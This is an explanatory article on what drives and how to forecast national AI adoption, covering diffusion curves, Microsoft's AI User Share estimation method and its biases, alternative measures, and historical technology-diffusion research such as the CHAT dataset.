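# What determines how fast different countries adopt AI, and how to forecast it

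## What it means for a country to adopt a technology

A country adopts a technology as its people and firms start using it. Countries differ widely in how fast this happens, even when the same products are available in all of them. In early 2026, about 48.6% of Norwegians aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request), compared with 31.2% of Danes, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Both countries are rich, nearly everyone in them is online, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are available in both.

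Economists have studied differences in technology adoption since at least 1957, when Zvi Griliches traced how farmers in different American states took up hybrid corn. The usual explanations are income, infrastructure, skills, competition between firms and regulation. For AI, they also include language and the age of the population. Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs, growth or security depend on adoption, since a new AI system changes little in a place where few people use it.

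### Capability, availability, adoption and intensity

People often talk about "adoption" without distinguishing four events that can happen years apart. First, a laboratory builds a system that can do something new. A company then starts selling it in a particular country, in a language that people there speak. Some people start to use it, and some of them eventually use it for a large part of their working day.

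American companies build most of the leading models and own much of the computing infrastructure, but the United States ranked only 24th in Microsoft's *global ai adoption 2025*, with 28.3% of working-age people using generative AI in the second half of that year. It rose to 21st by the next quarter. Singapore, which has built none of the frontier models, ranked second, with about twice the American share. Dating AI's effects on a country from a model's release leaves out the three steps in between.

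Strictly, *adoption* is the share of a country's people or firms that use a technology at all. *Intensity of use* is how much the adopters use it. A student who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who uses one all day count equally toward adoption, though the programmer may use it several thousand times as much.

Even a simple count of users depends on who is included. Nam (2026), in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, put South Korean adoption at 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. A few months later, a Bank of Korea survey of 16,342 employed people found that 66.5% used generative AI at work, according to Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026). The lower figure covers everyone of working age, including students, homemakers and the unemployed, but this explains only part of the gap. Roughly 70% of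 working-age South Koreans have jobs, so workers who use AI would alone make up about 47% of the age group. The rest of the gap must come from the later date or from surveying people instead of estimating their use from computer records. The survey also found limited productivity gains, a reminder that adoption can be high even when people use AI lightly or clumsily.

Two further terms describe delay. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimate that the average lag was 14 years for the personal computer, which they date to 1973, and two years for 4G mobile networks, which date from 2009. The *usage lag* is how many years earlier a leading country reached the same level of use. Vietnam in 1994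 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, so its usage lag was 14 years.

A chatbot that runs in a browser has an adoption lag close to zero in most countries, because the company can open the service to dozens of them on the same day. Norway and Denmark got ChatGPT at the same time, but adoption in the two countries differed afterwards. To compare them, economists need to describe the whole path of adoption.

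### The diffusion curve

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up, and then flatten out. The level at which it flattens is the *saturation level*. Iowa's farmers ended up planting hybrid seed on practically all their corn land, for example, whereas Griliches estimated lower ceilings for Southern states such as Alabama. A graph of the share of users over time, the *diffusion curve*, therefore looks like a stretched S, and the most common formula for it is the logistic curve:

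share = K / (1 + exp(−(a + b·t)))

Here t is time in years from a chosen start, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. K is the saturation level, which the share approaches as t grows and the exponential term shrinks towards zero. The number b sets the speed of adoption, and the share takes about 4.4/b years to climb from a tenth of K to nine-tenths of K. Together, a and b set the timing, since the share reaches half of K when t = −a/b. Growth is fastest at that point, at K·b/4 per year. If K is 80% and b is 1, the share is then rising by 20 percentage points a year.

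Countries can differ in any of the three numbers, and one year's figures are not enough to tell which. The four countries in this table are invented.

| Country | K | a | b | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80% | −2 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 79% |
| Late starter | 80% | −3.1 | 1 | 3% | 20% | 76% |
| Slow climber | 80% | −2 | 0.45 | 10% | 20% | 53% |
| Low ceiling | 40% | −2 | 1 | 5% | 20% | 39% |

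In year 2, the late starter, the slow climber and the country with the low ceiling are all at 20%, half the leader's level, with a usage lag of 1.1 years. By year 6, the late starter has nearly reached the leader's level, and its lag is still 1.1 years. The slow climber's lag has grown to more than three years. The country with the low ceiling is four years behind and will never get past 40%. A government that saw only the year 2 figures could not tell whether to do nothing, speed up adoption, or look for whatever is holding down the ceiling.

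Each number probably has different causes. Griliches found that seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most, which largely determined when hybrid corn arrived, and that the profit a farmer could make by switching explained much of how fast and how far its use then spread. For AI, a depends on when a usable product reaches a country. Prices, training and the example of other users affect b. K depends on how many people have a device, a connection and a task the tool can help with. By Microsoft's figures, 65.7% of people in the Global South, its grouping of poorer economies, have internet access, so adoption there cannot go much above two-thirds until more people come online.

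The formula suits adoption, which can never exceed 100%, better than intensity, which has no such limit. It also treats the ceiling, K, as fixed. But AI models improve much faster than hybrid corn seed did, and a tool that gains new abilities or a new language every few months can raise its ceiling while adoption is still rising towards the old one.

One explanation for the S-shaped path of adoption is that firms differ in how much they gain from a new tool. Suppose that most firms would gain a moderate amount, a few a great deal and a few almost nothing, and that the cost of the tool falls steadily. Each firm buys when its gain exceeds the cost, so the few with the most to gain buy first. As the cost falls through the middle of the range, many firms buy within a short time, leaving only those with little to gain. Fink and colleagues list size, ownership and workforce skills among the characteristics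 economists have used to explain which firms adopt first.

The other explanation is that people take up a tool after meeting others who use it, much as they catch an infection. The number of new users each year therefore depends on how many people already use the tool and how many still don't. The yearly increase in the share is b × share × (1 − share/K), and the logistic formula is the exact solution of that equation. The increase is small at the start, when there are few users to learn from, and at the end, when few non-users remain. Firms also watch their rivals, which may slow adoption if a tool's benefit shrinks once every competitor has it, or speed it up if firms hurry to be first.

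Both explanations are probably true of AI, but they have different consequences for policy. If learning drives the curve, a short campaign that creates early users can have lasting effects, because those users persuade others. If differences in how much people gain drive it, people who have not adopted may be right to wait, and a campaign will do little until the tool becomes cheaper or more useful to them. A good fit to the logistic formula does not show which process drives adoption, because both produce an S-shaped curve.

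### AI software and industrial robots

Much of the best research on automation and national differences concerns industrial robots, which are programmable machines, usually arms, that weld, lift, paint or assemble things in factories. Applying its conclusions to chatbots requires care because the two technologies spread in very different ways.

A person who wants to use AI software needs only a device and an internet connection. The provider pays for the expensive equipment, which sits in a data center, possibly on another continent. Many services have a free version, and users can drop one the same day if they dislike it. A factory owner who wants a robot must find the capital to buy it and hire specialists to fit it into the production line, program it and fence it off. Their work often costs as much as the robot arm or more, and the robot then stays in place for about ten years. Firms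 that want to connect AI to their own records and procedures fall somewhere in between, because they too must reorganize work and train staff before they see much benefit.

Robot adoption and AI adoption depend on different things. A country with little manufacturing will have few robots even if it is rich, but its office workers may use AI all day. A shortage of middle-aged production workers gives factory owners a reason to buy robots, but it doesn't give any particular group a reason to use chatbots.

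Statistics on AI software mostly measure adoption, the percentage of people or firms that use it. Statistics on robots mostly measure *robot density*, the number of industrial robots per thousand (or ten thousand) workers, which combines adoption with intensity of use. Two countries could have the same density even if one has a single large car plant full of robots and the other has one or two robots in each of several hundred workshops.

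### Regressions and instrumental variables

Most claims about what drives adoption rest on comparisons between countries, and the standard tool for these is the cross-country regression. On a graph with one dot per country, income on the horizontal axis and AI use on the vertical, the regression finds the straight line closest to the dots. The slope of the line is the average difference in AI use that goes with a one-unit difference in income. If the regression also includes variables such as schooling and internet access, the slope for income is an estimate of that difference between countries that are as similar in those variables as the data allow.

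Fink and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on 1,237 country-technology pairs to see whether newer technologies arrive sooner. The slope was −0.011, meaning that each later year of invention was associated with an adoption lag about 1.1% shorter. The year of invention accounted for 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lags. The slope was −0.007 for advanced economies alone and −0.012 for developing economies alone, so the choice of countries can change it considerably.

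*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper that introduced the AI User Share, reports a strong correlation across 147 economies between GDP and this measure, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Income may well be a cause, but the correlation doesn't establish that, because richer countries also tend to have better schools, more office jobs, faster connections and older populations, and any of these could explain it. A regression can separate these influences only to the extent that some countries have one without the others, and 147 economies do not offer many such cases. A researcher who tries enough combinations of variables on so few countries will also find some that fit by luck.

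The data contain fewer independent observations than countries. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), when Microsoft lacks the data for a direct estimate, it gives a country the average of its region. Several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values, and counting each one as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

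Microsoft bases its estimates of AI use mainly on data from Windows computers, which capture only part of the use on Apple devices, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts the data for each country's mix of devices and its internet penetration. The internet adjustment builds in some of the correlation between AI use and internet access, and any error in the device adjustment may well vary with income, since Apple devices are more common in rich countries.

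Economists sometimes get better evidence of causation by using an *instrumental variable*, a third factor that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, they may want to know whether aging leads a country to install robots. A simple comparison of countries could mislead, because a booming factory sector may buy robots and also attract young migrants, making the country younger and hiding part of any effect of aging. Birth rates from several decades ago are a possible instrument because they affect the age of today's workforce, and a current factory boom cannot have changed them.

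The method uses only the part of aging that past birth rates predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries where births fell early now have 10 more older workers per hundred middle-aged workers than other countries, and 4 more robots per thousand workers. Dividing 4 by 10 gives an estimated effect of 0.4 more robots per thousand workers for each additional older worker per hundred middle-aged workers.

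That estimate is valid only if two conditions hold. Past birth rates must predict aging, which researchers can check in the data. Birth rates must also affect the number of robots only through aging, which no test can fully establish. Births often fell early in countries that were also expanding schooling and industrializing, and both of those could increase the number of robots regardless of aging. Researchers try to adjust for such factors, but readers have to judge whether they have accounted for all the ones that matter.

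## How national AI use is measured and what the figures show

Nobody counts AI users worldwide, so any regression of AI use on income has to rely on estimates. Statistics offices ask about AI at different times and in different words, and those in many poor countries do not ask at all. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each know how many customers they have in a country, but not how many the others have. Researchers and journalists most often quote an estimate from Microsoft, which can record visits to AI websites through Windows, the operating system on most of the world's personal computers.

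### How Microsoft estimates the AI User Share

The AI User Share covers Windows users who let it send diagnostic data to Microsoft. Misra and colleagues calculate the percentage of these users who visited at least one of 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. Our World in Data points out that a single visit is enough to count, so the figure measures adoption, not intensity of use.

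Before calculating that percentage, the researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of total computer activity in the month, including time spent on AI. This is meant to leave out people who do most things on another device, since their AI use would not show up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people share their data. If 300 fall below 90 minutes, and 30 of them visit an AI site, while 280 of the other 700 do, the share is 31% without the filter and 40% with it.

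That is a sensible way to estimate how common AI use is among regular computer users. But the next step multiplies the result by a count of devices, and Misra and colleagues describe no such filter for that count. The 40% is therefore also applied to people who own a computer but rarely use it, which probably raises the estimate.

The device count allows for people who have no computer. The researchers take the number of Windows devices active in a country each month and divide it by Windows's share of the market, which gives the number of PCs and tablets of all makes. If 3 million Windows devices make up 75% of the market, the country has 4 million devices. Dividing by the working-age population gives a ratio of devices to people. This can exceed 1 in rich countries, where many people have one computer at work and another at home, so the researchers rescale it:

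device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

Countries at or above the 90th-percentile ratio of devices to working-age people get a factor of 1, and the country with the lowest ratio gets 0.1. The factor therefore gives a country's place on a scale, but the next calculation treats it as if it were the percentage of people who have a computer. If the country with the lowest ratio had 5 devices for every 100 working-age people, its factor of 0.1 would make its estimated AI use twice what the device count alone implies. Misra and colleagues add the 0.1 to keep the estimates for such countries from being unrealistically low.

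The mobile factor extends the estimate to phones. It is the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, based on data from the analytics company StatCounter. When a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead. They then subtract the people counted twice because they use AI on both a phone and a computer. They estimate this overlap by multiplying the desktop share by the mobile share, which assumes that using AI on one device is independent of using it on the other.

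Suppose that 40% of Microsoft users in a country visit AI sites, the device factor is 0.6 and the mobile factor is 0.8.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop users | 40% × 0.6 | 24% |
| Mobile users | 24% × 0.8 | 19.2% |
| Overlap | 24% × 19.2% | 4.6% |
| AI User Share | 24% + 19.2% − 4.6% | 38.6% |

The assumed overlap is probably too small, because people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to use it on their phones. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the resulting error to be slight. It might be larger. In the example, the AI User Share would be 33.6% if half of the mobile users also used AI on a computer, and 24% if all of them did.

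Phones make AI use harder to measure in countries where few people own a computer. Where phones carry three times as much web traffic as computers, a desktop share of 5% becomes 15% on phones and about 19% in total. Microsoft has observed only the 5%, and it estimates the rest by assuming that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their browsing. The estimate could be too high if people prefer a keyboard for long questions, or too low if they use chatbots through apps that web-traffic figures do not include.

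### Countries where few people share their data

In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to send diagnostic data. When the share of users who agree (the opt-in rate) is below the world average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own figure with the global one:

blended share = global share × (1 − r) + country's share × r

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If a country's opt-in rate is half the average, r is 0.5. If 50% of the Windows users who share data there visit AI sites, and the global figure is 20%, the blended share is 35%. The researchers then apply the device and mobile factors to this share.

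Blending protects the estimates from small and unrepresentative samples, but it also pulls countries toward the world average. A European country with high AI use, but where privacy concerns make people less willing to share data, will appear to use less AI than it does. Blending also understates growth. If the country's own figure rose from 50% to 60% while the global figure stayed the same, the blended share would rise only from 35% to 40%. Blending could explain part of the gap between Norway and Denmark if Danes share their data less often than Norwegians.

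### Countries with little or no data

Microsoft's figures cover 147 economies, but Misra and colleagues had enough data to estimate AI use separately for only 111 of them. The other 36, some of them large, have only a regional average. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, therefore has the same figure as Niger, 8.71%, although the paper's own numbers imply that about 39% of people are online in Nigeria and 24% in Niger.

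Dividing these averages by a country-specific figure can produce absurd results. Misra and colleagues also report AI use as a percentage of people with internet access, which comes to 55% for Burundi and 46% for Norway. Burundi's figure is so high because the calculation divides an average for all of East Africa by the roughly 12% of Burundians who are online.

According to the paper, data are limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. This matters most for China because of its size. Misra and colleagues estimate that China's AI User Share rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, which would have given China more than 195 million users, the most of any country. Their table of countries lists China at 15.4% because it averages months going back to late 2024. The true figure is probably higher, because the 19 tools include DeepSeek, Baidu's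 ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Russia and Iran are on Microsoft's list of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between mid-2025 and early 2026, with increases of about 25% and 31%. Those increases are less reliable than South Korea's because they are based on so little data.

In every country, the AI User Share also misses AI built into other software, such as the summaries above search results or an assistant inside a messaging app, because it covers only tools that people visit directly. That omission grows as companies put AI into more products. The measure doesn't capture heavier use by people who already count as users either. According to Microsoft, the number of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.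 Over roughly the same period, the world's AI User Share rose from 15.1% to 17.8%.

### The latest figures

Microsoft published its estimates for the second quarter of 2026 on September 21, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from Nam, from a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The earlier figures come from Microsoft's own publications.

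| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
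| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | – | 22.5% | 24.7% |

凤凰网 gives 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates in the second quarter, but that was the first-quarter figure. Nam and RYT9 both give 73.3%, so 70.1% is almost certainly a mistake.

The world figure is much closer to the Global South's than to the Global North's because about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. The world has roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% is about a billion users.

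Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But AI use grew by 26% in the North over that year and by 24% in the South, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Northerners were 1.75 times as likely as Southerners to use generative AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely in the second quarter of 2026. When two regions follow the same diffusion curve but one started later, the gap in points widens at least until the leader passes half of its saturation level, so the widening gap does not show that the South is on a slower path.

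South Korea has gained the most of the large economies, rising from 25th place in mid-2025 to 12th. Japan is still far behind but had the largest proportional increase in the latest quarter, about 10%. Microsoft attributes part of both countries' growth to models that handle Korean and Japanese better. Saudi Arabia rose from 30th to 25th in the same quarter.

The "stall" in MediaPost's headline describes the American rank better than American use. The rank stayed at 21st, but use rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points the previous quarter. Growth also slowed in Norway, from 2.2 points to 0.8, and in Singapore, from 2.5 to 0.9. These countries may be approaching their saturation levels, but the slowdown could also be seasonal, since students are probably heavy users of chatbots and many of them finish their classes in May or June. One quarter of data is too little to distinguish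 between these explanations.

### Other ways of counting

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes the *Anthropic AI Usage Index*, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 1% of the world's working-age people and 3% of Claude conversations scores 3, and a country scores below 1 if its share of use is smaller than its share of working-age people. The index combines how many people use Claude with how much each person uses it, so ten thousand programmers who each start a hundred conversations a month raise a country's score as much as a million people who start one each. It is also relative, so if use doubled everywhere, no country's score would change. Since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, the index cannot fill the largest gaps in Microsoft's data.

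Web-traffic estimates come from companies such as Similarweb and Semrush, which use panels of internet users to estimate how many visits each site receives and from where. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank study by Liu and Wang, used Semrush's data to estimate AI use among internet users. Misra and colleagues compared their own ranking with the World Bank's, which measures visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Singapore, the United States and Canada ranked high on both, but Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis topped the World Bank's list. In such small populations, a few heavy users or unusual panel members can shift the average a lot.

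A newer version of the method counts visitors instead of visits. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the OECD, estimated how many different people visited the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites each month and divided by total population. Across the 40 or so countries of the Global Partnership on AI, the average share rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%.

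Singapore's 63% and Microsoft's 63.4% agree partly by accident. Mollins and colleagues divide by the whole population, including children and the elderly, while Microsoft divides by the working-age population. If nearly all of the visitors were of working age, 63% of the whole population would be more than 80% of that group. The two measures also differ on growth. In Japan and Turkey, web visitors more than doubled during 2025, while Microsoft's figures for both countries rose by only about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The periods do not match exactly, but that cannot explain all of the difference.

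Web traffic data also miss some AI use. Mollins and colleagues leave out AI that reaches people through other software or through the programming interfaces that businesses use. Counts of website visitors also exclude people who only use an app. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites Similarweb estimates of more than 550 million monthly users of ChatGPT's mobile app, and close to 500 million devices that visited its website in August 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the two groups overlap, and OpenAI's own count of its users is higher than Similarweb's.

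Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly. A worker survey can detect AI use on any device and in any program, as long as respondents realize they are using it. But it covers only people with jobs, and its results depend on the wording of the question. Asking whether someone has ever used AI at work gives a higher figure than asking whether they used it last week. Some employees may also hide their use if their employer helps run the survey.

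Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, including older ones such as image recognition. Such a survey counts a company with one chatbot on its website the same as one that has reorganized every department around AI, and it may count a company whose staff all use ChatGPT on private accounts as a non-user. The results also depend on which firms answer. Misra and colleagues cite a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business, while they estimated that 15% of working-age people used it at the time. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve paper, that adoption is growing rapidly among American firms and consumers, but most firms use AI lightly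 or not at all.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI User Share | People aged 15 to 64 who visit any of 19 AI tools | Intensity of use, AI inside other software, much of China, Russia and Iran |
| Anthropic AI Usage Index | Claude use relative to working-age population | Every other company's tools, countries without Claude |
| Web traffic | Visits or visitors to chatbot websites | Many app users, business systems, AI inside other software |
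| Worker surveys | Employees who report using AI at work | People without jobs, use that workers do not notice or admit |
| Eurostat's firm survey | Firms with ten or more employees that use any listed AI technology | Small firms, employees' private accounts, intensity of use |

Israel's rank depends heavily on the measure used. It came first when Anthropic introduced its index in September 2025, with a score of about 7, but only 12th in Microsoft's figures for mid-2025, at 33.9%. Both rankings could be right. Israel has a large software industry, and programmers are among the heaviest users of Claude, so a moderate share of Israelis may be using it a great deal.

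Microsoft's and Eurostat's figures for Denmark are harder to reconcile. Microsoft put Danish use at 28.7% in the second half of 2025, behind Ireland, France, Spain and several other EU members and just ahead of Italy, at 27.8%. In Eurostat's 2025 survey of individuals, about 48% of Danes aged 16 to 74 said they had used generative AI, the highest share in the EU, compared with about 20% in Italy. Danish firms also led the EU in Eurostat's business survey, with 42% using AI against an average of 20%.

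All of these figures except the last describe individuals' use of generative AI, and the Eurostat survey included people in their late sixties and early seventies, who use AI less, so it should have given Denmark a lower figure than Microsoft did. Danes may exaggerate their use, but they would have to exaggerate far more than Italians to explain the gap. Microsoft's method is a more likely explanation. Blending would lower the Danish figure if few Danes share their data, and Danes own many Apple devices, whose use Microsoft mostly has to infer. About 56% of Norwegians in the Eurostat survey had used generative AI, which put Norway about 8 percentage points ahead of Denmark, compared with nearly 18 in Microsoft's figures.

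## How earlier technologies spread between countries

Figures on AI use go back only a few years, too short a time to tell whether countries that start behind stay behind. Records of older technologies cover two centuries, and economists have used them to separate two reasons a country may use little of a technology. The technology may have arrived late, or the people who have it may use it lightly. The difference matters for AI because ChatGPT reached most countries at almost the same time.

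### The CHAT dataset

Most of this research draws on the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT), which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built with several colleagues. CHAT covers 104 technologies in 161 countries from about 1800 to 2003 (Comin and Hobijn, *The CHAT Dataset*, 2009). Of these technologies, 44 are medical, and the others include steamships, looms, the telegraph, tractors, bank cards and the internet.

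Each series in CHAT measures the machines in a country, such as the tonnage of its sailing ships, what people produced with a technology, such as tons of steel from blast oxygen furnaces, or how many people used it, such as households with cable television. Most of the series combine adoption with intensity of use. Card payments per person, for example, equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the number of payments per cardholder. CHAT contains only the combined figure, because separating the two parts would require surveys of individual people and firms, which few countries ran for most of these technologies.

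Measuring whether countries have a technology, but not how intensively they use it, can hide most of the differences between them. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) cites a 1987 study of cotton mills by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Around 1910, mills in many countries had spindles and looms, but differences in how intensively they used them accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries. A survey that asked mill owners only whether they had these machines would have found almost no difference.

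CHAT has large gaps. When Comin and Martí Mestieri later looked for technologies with good data on both rich and poor countries, they kept 25, and only nine countries had figures for all 25. Some series also continue into a technology's decline, as with sailing ships, so researchers have to decide when it stopped spreading and began to be replaced.

### Why the S-curve often fails

Because intensity has no fixed ceiling, the logistic curve may not describe it well. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito tested how much this matters by fitting a logistic curve to 5,678 country-technology pairs, such as electricity in Kenya. They excluded 1,291 pairs whose data began too late to show any bend, and 466 in which a newer technology was replacing the old one.

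Comin and Mestieri report that the logistic curve fitted badly in 53% of the remaining 3,921 pairs. The most common problem, in 1,098 pairs, was a ceiling that kept rising, as it did for cars, air freight and personal computers. In other pairs the curve put a technology's arrival before its invention, or implied that use was shrinking when nothing had replaced it. Cars per person in Tanzania fell, for instance, because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

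Even if a logistic curve describes the share of Norwegians who use a chatbot, it's a poor guide to how many messages they will send.

### Separating late arrival from light use

When Comin and Mestieri plotted the logarithm of electricity production in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya, the four lines had much the same shape. Each rose steeply and then bent towards a slower, steadier climb. The lines looked like copies of one curve that someone had moved to the right and down by different amounts. A simple equation describes such a curve:

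log use = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − invention year − D)

Here t is the year and D is the adoption lag, so the expression in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. For a given technology, b2 and b3 are the same in every country. D and b1 vary by country, with D moving the curve sideways and b1 moving it up or down.

Economists can find D, the year the technology arrived, from the bend in the curve. In the equation, use grows each year by b2 + b3/(years since arrival). If b2 is 0.01 and b3 is 1, use grows by 21% a year five years after the technology arrives and by 3% a year fifty years after. An economist who knows b2 and b3 can therefore calculate the arrival date from a growth rate. Growth of 11% in 1940 would mean that the technology arrived in 1930, even if records began only in 1935.

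Once D is known, b1 measures intensity of use. Suppose three hypothetical countries adopt a technology that dates from 1900, with the same b2 and b3 as before.

| Country | D | b1 | Growth in 1940 | Use in 1940, leader = 100 | Growth in 2000 | Use in 2000, leader = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 years | 0 | 4.3% | 100 | 2.1% | 100 |
| Late adopter | 30 years | 0 | 11.0% | 33 | 2.4% | 78 |
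| Light user | 10 years | −0.69 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.1% | 50 |

In 1940 the late adopter is further behind than the light user, but its use is growing more than twice as fast. A late start matters less as the decades pass, while the light user stays at half the leader's level. The usage lag does not distinguish between these cases. Vietnam's 14-year lag in personal computers could have come from late arrival, light use or both. The same is true of Uruguay's 41-year lag in electricity, since it produced as much per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949.

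The equation that economists estimate also adjusts for income, since richer countries buy more of most things and pay higher wages to the people who make them. The economic explanation for the bend is that new versions of a technology keep appearing, and a country gains a lot from the first few but less from each later one.

Researchers estimate b2 and b3 from countries with long, reliable records, then apply those values to all other countries. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* uses only the United States for this step. In its example, the shapes of the curves for steam and motor ships imply that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

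The method assumes that the bend is the same in every country. Comin and Hobijn tested this by letting each country have its own bend, and could not reject a common one in 69% of cases. With a larger dataset, Comin and Mestieri could not reject it in 94%. These results are only partly reassuring, because tests on short or noisy series rarely reject any assumption. Anything else that bends a country's curve, such as a war or a debt crisis, could also be mistaken for a late or early arrival.

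Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs in their 2008 draft, mostly because the equation put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Some African countries' curves bent the wrong way after decolonization or civil war. Discarding such cases is reasonable, but the results probably describe countries with good statistics and fairly calm histories better than they describe others.

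### Adoption lags and income

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention than older ones, and according to the paper's 2008 draft, this acceleration began long before the digital era.

Comin and Hobijn attribute at least 25% of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption. They get this figure by putting the estimated adoption lags into a growth model in which a country's productivity depends on how recent its technology is. If income in the leading countries grows by 2% a year, a country that adopts every technology 35 years late will have about half their income per person.

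The 25% therefore comes from a calculation that assumes late adoption makes countries poorer. It doesn't test whether poverty also delays adoption, though poverty surely does to some extent. Japan's adoption lags shrank sharply during its rapid growth from the late nineteenth century, as did those of the fast-growing East Asian economies after 1950. One would expect this whether faster adoption raises incomes or higher incomes speed up adoption.

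### Lags converged but intensity diverged

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated the adoption lag and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is included, with the rest of the world. Their trend lines imply the following typical values.

| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity in other countries, Western = 100 |
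|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55 |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37 |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25 |

New technologies now reach poorer countries only a little later than rich ones, but poorer countries use them much less intensively. A technology's year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries, so many technologies are far from the trend line.

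The trends may explain much of the modern gap in income. Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the others in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends into a growth model, the gap in the model widened by a factor of 2.95 over that period, about three-quarters of the actual 3.9. Other reasonable assumptions about the sources of growth gave factors of roughly 2.5 to 3.3.

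In the model, late arrival caused about half of the widening of the income gap in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shrinking lags helped poorer countries catch up, but falling intensity more than offset this. With intensity held at its pre-industrial level, the model's income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

They could not explain why intensity diverged. Recent inventions are no more likely than old ones to need a lot of capital, so rising capital costs don't explain it. Geography hasn't changed, and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries, so neither of those explains it. Because the cause is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the trend should continue for a technology as different as AI.

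Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended many of CHAT's series to 2020 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared use per person in the poorest and richest fifths of countries, without adjusting for income.

| Technology | Earlier level in the poorest fifth, richest = 100 | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone subscriptions | 0 (1980) | 64 (2020) |
| People with internet access | 0 (1990) | 26 (2020) |
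| Passenger cars | 3 (1930) | 33 (2020) |
| Electricity consumption | 2.7 (1970) | 2.5 (2010) |
| Tractors per hectare | 4.6 (1960) | 2.5 (2010) |

Consumer products have spread widely across countries, while gaps in the use of technologies that firms and farms use to produce goods have closed more slowly or not at all. AI is used in both ways, so the gap between countries could close for personal chatbots and stay open for AI in business.

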